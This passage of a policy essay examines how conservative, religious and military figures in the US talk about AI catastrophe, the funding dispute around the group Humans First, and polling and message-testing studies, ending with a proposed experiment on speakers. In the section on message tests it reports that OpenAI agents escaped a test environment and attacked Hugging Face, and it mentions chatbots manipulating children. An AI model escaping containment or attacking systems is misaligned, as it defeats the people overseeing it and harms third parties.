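Another signatory, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller of the University of New Mexico, had asked for much more. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, a gathering of nationalist politicians, writers and activists that helped JD Vance rise to prominence. About 1,200 people registered, including many who worked for the administration.

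Miller argued in a talk that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all of humanity, would be disastrous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction and put its probability at well over 50% if anyone builds such a system. He had found that many listeners consider extinction too speculative or distant to worry about, so he spent most of the talk on what conservatives would lose even if everyone survived.

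In his account, AI tutors would teach children the secular values of Californian engineers. Families would live on welfare that AI companies paid for, and artificial companions would replace husbands and wives. He compared AI systems to immigrants who take jobs without sharing the country's traditions, and called superintelligence a false god. He proposed an immediate worldwide halt to its development and a campaign to treat the people building it as traitors and apostates.

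Miller's talk gives conservatives reasons of their own to distrust AI companies, but most of those reasons don't lead to the worldwide halt he wants. A father who worries about AI girlfriends can ask for a law on them, and someone who fears unemployment can ask for slower adoption or higher taxes on the companies. Only the first of Miller's five dangers clearly requires a halt, and he said his listeners found that one hardest to take seriously. His comparison with immigrants would also offend many of the liberals whose votes a ban would need.

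Miller did answer the objection about China. He argued that if superintelligence destroys whoever builds it, neither country would be tempted to cheat on a ban once both understood this. The argument depends on both governments being nearly certain of disaster. Miller said that most AI safety experts put the risk of extinction at 20% or more. A government that believed the figure was 20% might still gamble if it thought its rival would otherwise win.

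Miller also suggested that Xi Jinping might see superintelligence as a threat to the Communist Party's power. This has seemed more plausible since September 2026, when, according to the Los Angeles Times, China's spy chief warned that AI development could endanger the party's control of the country.

### Bannon and Sanders at the same event

The day after Trump's posts about a hoax, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, and nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

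Sanders warned about AI that surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control. He announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and called for a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. He said regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". He also called Trump's ignorance of the subject embarrassing, which probably made it harder for Trump's supporters to join him.

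Bannon has called AI the most dangerous technology in human history and has spent more than a year warning his audience about job losses. At the assembly, he told the crowd, "We're not doomers", and attacked the arrogance of the technology companies. He wanted to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories back to China and to "quarantine" every part of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

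The two men agreed mainly about who had too much power. Their policies on China are in tension, although a country could in principle follow both. During the Cold War, the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. A joint campaign would still have to decide which policy comes first, and Bannon wanted the break with China before any domestic rules.

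Some free-market conservatives share the concern but are more wary of regulation. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who worked with the broadcaster Glenn Beck endorses Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and the power of Silicon Valley. He is reluctant to call for new regulation because he thinks it usually creates more problems than it solves, but he also thinks neither Congress nor the market can responsibly ignore AI. People like him might accept a narrow law against catastrophic risks more readily than a broad one, though his stated fears are about liberty and work rather than catastrophe.

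### Pastors, a pope and an evangelical editor

Fortune reports that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of false god. This objection has little to do with safety, because if treating a machine as all-knowing is idolatry, it is still idolatry when the machine does exactly what it is told.

Pope Leo XIV has raised different concerns. Soon after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that AI poses new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, and compared it with an earlier industrial revolution. Miller quoted this to the national conservatives in a talk about the end of civilisation. But a Catholic could agree with everything the Pope said and want only fair wages and a right to human contact. A campaigner who quoted the Pope's words in support of a ban on superintelligence would be overstating what he said.

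Russell Moore writes directly about loss of control. He used to lead the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and now writes for the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*. Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asks why nobody cares that the heads of the leading AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. He wants readers to separate their dislike of the executives from the question of whether the executives are right. This is good advice, and Moore also needs readers to apply it to him. He has criticised Trump for a decade, so evangelicals who admire the president may regard him much as Republicans regard Bob Inglis.

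The executives' warnings also reached conservative Christians through the broadcaster CBN, which covered them in September under the headline *Gambling with Our Lives* (2026). Religious leaders of several denominations attended the Pro-Human Assembly, where they joined parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Those parents are powerful witnesses to a harm that has already happened, and a legislator moved by them would probably start with rules for chatbots.

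In September, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* reported differing views among several British scientists and ministers on whether AI could cause human extinction. John Wyatt, a research scientist, considered the possibility "overblown" but thought AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems. Gavin Merrifield, who runs the group Christians in Science, was cynical about companies that began to urge caution just as their investments looked shaky. David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth based on a materialist worldview.

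Two of the others compared AI with the Tower of Babel, the biblical story in which people try to build a tower to heaven and God scatters them. One used it to argue for caution, while the other also found hope in it, because God's plans for humanity continued afterwards. A sermon on Babel could therefore leave a congregation either alarmed or reassured about AI. These voices were British, and American evangelicals may see things differently.

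### Retired officers and the "AI-first" Defense Department

Few military figures have warned publicly about superintelligence. The most senior is Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, also signed. Mullen is harder to dismiss as a partisan than Rice or Bannon because he served presidents of both parties.

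A serving officer who warned about AI risk would have to contradict the Defense Department's slogans. In memos issued in late 2025 and early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" fighting force, according to *How the military is computing the killing chain*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze Media. One project, Swarm Forge, pairs elite troops with engineers to experiment with drone swarms. Another aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. In the memos, Hegseth treats falling behind a rival in AI as seriously as falling behind in nuclear weapons. Blaze Media was plainly uneasy about these plans.

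The department's September graphic about "Americanism" and effective altruism also proclaimed an "AI-FIRST WAR DEPARTMENT". Nicastro (2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*) wrote in *The American Conservative* that the White House had settled on beating China as its main argument and was trying out effective altruism as the enemy at home. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Hegseth had made a similar complaint earlier in the year, during the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

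The slogan conflates whether the military should use AI with whether anyone should build a system smarter than all of humanity. A general can want more drones and better intelligence software and still think that nobody should build such a system. The ban that Mullen signed would not stop the army from using AI to draft reports. But a soldier who reads that the choice is between Americanism and effective altruism will not learn that a person can hold both views.

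Effective altruism is easy to attack. It grew out of a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to the most effective charities, an idea two Oxford philosophers promoted from 2009. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in a 2024 survey, 70% of members leaned left and their average age was 32. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known supporter, went to prison for fraud. The movement's money has also gone to both sides of the argument over AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the movement, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, years before it became a main funder of groups that want to restrain AI companies.

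Forlini suggests that the attacks may have backfired, because public hostility to AI seems to have grown since they began. As evidence, she cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Politico finished that poll around the time the department posted its graphic, so the poll can't measure how the attacks affected opinion.

### Who paid for Humans First

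Conservatives who favour regulation have faced the same suspicion. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel calls Humans First astroturf, a campaign that hides its real backers behind apparent grassroots support. He argues that effective altruists knew conservatives distrusted them, so they recruited people from Bannon's circle to promote the same regulations with different messaging.

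He is right about much of the history. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, the idea came partly from Joe Allen, a former *War Room* editor who had used the phrase "Humans First" since at least May 2025. That summer Allen began talks with two leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches AI's dangers and lobbies on them. In January 2026 one of them, Oliver Zhang, and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the centre lent it start-up money. The group went public in March as a nonpartisan movement, with Kremer in charge of the right and a progressive organiser, Alexander McCoy, in charge of the left. In April it became a purely conservative group, and Kremer became its chair.

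Effective altruism's money reached the centre through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It had given the centre more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and Schachtel puts the total at more than $12 million. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder. Transformer therefore has a reason to be gentle with Humans First, which makes the unflattering parts of its account more believable.

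Kremer denies that anyone controls her. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner for *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not donated to the centre for several years, and that the group had separated from the centre before she joined. She later told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the centre's loan, and declined to say how large it was.

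Her answers are compatible with what Transformer found, but they leave out what matters most to her critics, which is that Humans First may have depended on the centre for its first money even if it was already a separate legal body when she arrived. It is unclear whether the group has other funders, because it didn't answer Transformer's question. Publishing the size of the loan and a list of donors would do more to settle the matter than further denials.

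Other charges are weaker. The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's agenda, calculated that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total includes general grants to non-profits and left-leaning political causes, so it is a poor guide to how much they spent on AI. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien reports that Humans First used an organising platform for progressives and had staff from left-wing campaigns. He also presents its "nonpartisan" label as a retreat from a conservative one, but the nonpartisan label came first. The left-wing staff date from the months when the group had a left wing, although Transformer found over the summer that the two halves had not fully separated.

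Schachtel also claims that the real aim is to censor what AI systems say. The letter did mention disinformation, which gives conservatives some reason to ask what the government would test for. But most of the risks it listed, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, have nothing to do with political speech.

The people making these accusations also have interests. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a rival advocacy group. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. That political fund is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Logan Dobson, a vice president of the consultancy Targeted Victory, claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a Humans First photograph were AI-generated. When Transformer looked into the industry's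 side for *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, Leamer replied by listing Transformer's ties to effective altruism.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a broader version of the charge in November 2025. He said "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI, and cited as evidence polls in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought its benefits outweighed its harms (Fortune, 2025). The two countries differ in so many ways, including how freely people criticise official policy, that the gap can't show what effect any donor had. Fortune also reported a reply that the funding supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

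None of this shows that the conservatives involved are insincere. Even Schachtel allows that Bannon and Beck may have reached their views independently, and he accuses the organisers of using those views, not creating them. Allen, a co-founder, never believed AI would lead to collective ruin. He objected to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape the limits of human nature, which he thinks should trouble Christians in particular. Kremer says she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and had not heard of effective altruism until a couple of months before she spoke to Transformer. Allen and Kremer were poor choices if the centre wanted people to repeat its own arguments about extinction.

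### Arguments over a partisan movement

Kremer makes a practical case for a conservative group. She told the Washington Examiner that the left and right use different words and organise differently, and she told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust those they work with. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party veteran who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended her because she can bring out crowds and handle the press. A supporter of separate groups could add that they mean progressives don't have to share a platform with someone who disputes the 2020 election result.

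Allen left when the group split, because he wanted a movement outside both parties. The split did not satisfy conservative critics, whose attacks grew sharper afterwards, and it lost the group some goodwill on the left. Before a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, that summer, several progressives emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, to say they were worried about the group's politics.

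Spaziani wanted to stop the data centre and had not known about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally until a journalist told her. Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties protested together, and few of those who spoke to Transformer knew much about Humans First beyond its name. Their anger was real and Humans First had not created it, but it was about the data centre, and they had not endorsed a view on whether humanity might lose control of AI.

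In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that AI safety is a poor subject for a mass movement, whatever its politics. He says that people who join a movement commit to a broad idea and a few specific demands, and often feel betrayed when its leaders change those demands. Humans First has already shifted its focus from testing AI models toward opposing data centres, and it planned a bus tour against them for September. If Congress offered strict safety tests in return for faster data-centre construction, a group that cares most about catastrophe should probably accept, but Kremer would then have to explain the deal to the people in Kenilworth.

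Forlini reports a fear that the administration's attacks could break up the common ground on AI rules that has begun to form between the parties. Kremer's group offers some protection against this, because she was a January 6 organiser and is hard to label a progressive. But she could also put Democrats off AI rules, as Republican economists put them off cap and trade by endorsing it.

Secrecy would make both problems worse. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer criticises Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards in elections, for keeping its operations opaque while accusing Leading the Future of hiding its aims. A voter who learns about a hidden donor from a group's opponents is likely to wonder what else the group has left out, even if the donation was legal and the group's warning about AI is true.

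## Tests of who persuades people about AI risk

In July 2026 the research firm Engagious tested a script about the dangers of AI on groups of conservatives and liberals. The script argued that catastrophe should be taken seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

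In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. Engagious combined dial tests with focus-group discussions, and ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, what scores they gave or who paid for the work.

In the script for the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

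The hack may well be a better argument than the executives' opinions, but the two rounds aren't enough to show that, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In August it added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear about the executives, the hack, both or neither in the same week.

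The tests also can't show how conservatives react to Musk, who backed Trump in 2024 and might seem the best placed of the three to persuade them. The script named all three men together, so naming Altman and Amodei could have cancelled out any persuasive effect of naming Musk.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) asked about only one messenger, Musk. In March and April, 1,087 adults heard his statement that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and recorded spoken answers to a question about him. The warning made an impression on many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk, and several pointed out that he was building AI himself. Trusting Musk to manage AI is different from believing his warning, though. The survey also asked about sexualised images that Musk's chatbot had produced, and if that question came first,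 it probably made the answers about him less favourable.

### A scientist or a journalist

The clearest randomised test of how a speaker affects opinions about AI is about electricity use rather than catastrophic risk. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text about AI and the environment. The text was either positive, about energy savings, or negative, about AI's huge power use, and it came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

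| Change compared with no message | Scientist | Journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who said it. The source made a significant difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. If the researchers compared the two sources on all 14 outcomes the paper reports, for both kinds of text, chance alone would produce one or two differences like this.

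The two sources were fairly similar, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither had a known party affiliation, so the experiment can't measure whether people find a source more persuasive when it shares their political identity.

The measure closest to catastrophic risk was people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general, which the negative texts lowered by 10.5 points. The scientist's version and the journalist's both had a clear effect. But a person can decide that AI is bad for humanity because it wastes electricity, without believing that it might kill everyone. People also have some experience of electricity bills and power stations but none of losing control of a superhuman machine, so they might rely more on the speaker when judging that risk.

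### Whom Americans say they trust

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey, published by the Future of Life Institute, that asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The top answers were university and non-profit AI researchers, international bodies, and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 69% chose researchers or international bodies, and that AI companies and their leaders ranked lower.

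One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women. The published results don't rank the trusted sources separately for each party. This is a limitation because "international bodies" may not appeal to people who agree with Trump about globalist schemes.

In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults a slightly different question, about whom they trust to make decisions on AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat, compared with 36% for Congress. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

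University researchers may not be the best people to deliver the warnings, despite the trust they receive in these polls. The people who say they trust researchers may already agree with them, which would leave few minds to change. General trust in scientists has not led most Republicans to accept the scientific view of climate change. Respondents are also judging researchers as a group, and when a particular researcher says something unwelcome, listeners can decide that this one is biased.

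Distrust of a speaker needn't make a warning useless either, if the warning goes against the speaker's own interest.

Data from Eom and colleagues suggest that trust in science has little to do with fear of AI. The researchers sorted people by how much authority they give to science. Of those who give it the most, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of those who give it the least. But similar shares of the two groups, 48% and 53% respectively, considered AI very or extremely risky for society. People who distrust scientists evidently have other reasons to worry about AI. That is a big difference from climate change, where most of the bad news comes from scientists.

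People who reject the warnings don't usually give the speaker as their reason. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Asked why they disagreed, about 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. A better-liked speaker would not answer any of these objections, although people may not notice how much a speaker influences them. The hack of Hugging Face at least partly counters the last objection, which may be why it did well in Engagious's second round.

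### Tests of the message alone

Several larger studies have compared messages about AI without comparing speakers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw four messages at a time, picked at random from a set of 18, and chose the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last with most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

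This is good evidence about which topics people prefer, but it doesn't show whether a pastor or a general could make messages about extinction more persuasive. Those messages may still have had an effect despite ranking last, because participants had to put something last. The ranking does matter for designing messenger experiments, because if a pastor talks about children and a scientist talks about extinction, the pastor will probably do better because of the topic alone.

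In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans using real quotations about AI, but removed the speakers' names so that people would judge only the words. The survey therefore did not test the effect of famous speakers.

| Whose words (participants saw no names) | Agree |
|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | 44% |
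| Sam Altman | 38% |
| David Sacks | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 32% |

The Pope asked the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", which is hard to object to, while Hawley accused AI of working against the working man. The gap between the two quotations therefore reflects how mild the Pope's words were. Showing the names to a random half of the participants would have measured the effect of each name at almost no extra cost.

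The same survey included an experiment on candidates for Congress. Each participant learned about one candidate, with a randomly chosen party and position on AI, and said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that person. Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. So a Republican who criticises AI companies on this issue may not lose support, as Bob Inglis seems to have done over climate change. But Toscano, who signed the Humans First letter, and Stone themselves advise caution about how people say they would vote. The experiment also did not measure whether candidates persuaded anyone to support their positions on AI.

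### Studies that come close

No published experiment appears to have varied a speaker's party, faith or military service in a warning about AI catastrophe. The closest studies each lack an essential part of such a test.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered them. Like the studies of Katharine Hayhoe's lectures, this one had no group that heard a different speaker. The participants had also chosen to attend, and 93% already considered the risk a global priority.

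*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that didn't mention existential risk. Because each author had a different text, the study can't separate the effect of Russell's reputation from the effect of his arguments.

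*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a trial registered in August, concerns the listener's identity. Some participants think about an economic group they belong to, some about a cultural group, and the rest about neither. All then divide $100 between four organisations and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. Nobody delivers a warning, and none of the policies is specifically about catastrophe.

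The trial is also small for its purpose. With 600 to 800 participants, it could reliably detect a difference between the two kinds of group only if that difference were at least about half a standard deviation, which is roughly six times the average effect of a climate message.

### The experiment that is missing

The missing experiment would give all participants the same warning that humans could lose control of AI. Researchers would randomly attribute it to a Republican politician, a Democratic politician, a pastor, a retired officer or a scientist. A control group would see the warning without a named source, so researchers could measure each speaker's effect. The text would have to sound natural from all five, so it couldn't quote Scripture or tell people to trust the experts. Researchers should use several speakers of each kind, because a single pastor might be persuasive for reasons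 unrelated to being a pastor.

Half of each group would also read a statement from a leader of their own party who dismisses the danger. Two more groups would get no warning, and only one of them would read the leader's statement, to measure the effect of the statement by itself.

Trump has called the idea a hoax, so researchers already have a statement to show Republicans. A statement for Democrats is harder to find because leaders such as Barack Obama have been warning about AI, and researchers might have to invent a Democratic leader who opposes the idea. It would be safer to use the leader's statement mainly to test Republicans. Many of them will have already heard Trump's view, so the experiment would measure the effect of a reminder, which is probably smaller than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

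If a Republican speaker does persuade Republicans, the leader's statement would also help explain why. The explanations predict different results when researchers compare the Republican speaker with the unnamed speaker.

| Why the Republican speaker persuades | His gain among Democrats | His gain among Republicans who also read Trump's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans trust a fellow member | Little or none | Smaller, if he now seems disloyal |
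| He shows that Republicans may believe it | Little or none | Mostly disappears |
| The warning is surprising from him | About as large as among Republicans | The same or larger |

The first two predictions are similar, so researchers should also ask participants how many Republicans they think share the speaker's view and whether the speaker seems like a real Republican. For the pastor, researchers should compare churchgoers with everyone else, and for the officer, veterans with everyone else, rather than comparing people by party.

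The study should measure belief and policy support separately, and it must ask about policies that don't already have overwhelming support. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, so no speaker could raise support much further. When asked to choose between safety rules and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. A question like that would show whether a speaker can win support for a policy that requires sacrifice.

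A test would be better still if it asked people to take a real action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to sign a petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would sign, but about 3% did. The experiment varied the claims about AI's economic effects in a fictitious political statement, but not who made them. A pessimistic statement raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points.

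Participants would answer the questions immediately and again a month later. AI news could change a lot of minds in that month, but random assignment means every group would see much the same news, so the differences between speakers would still be meaningful. Participants dropping out is a greater danger, and detecting a 5-point shared-identity advantage between any two of the speakers already takes about 31,000 people, or perhaps 16,000 if researchers also ask about opinions beforehand. It would be worth spending a good part of the budget on paying participants to return.
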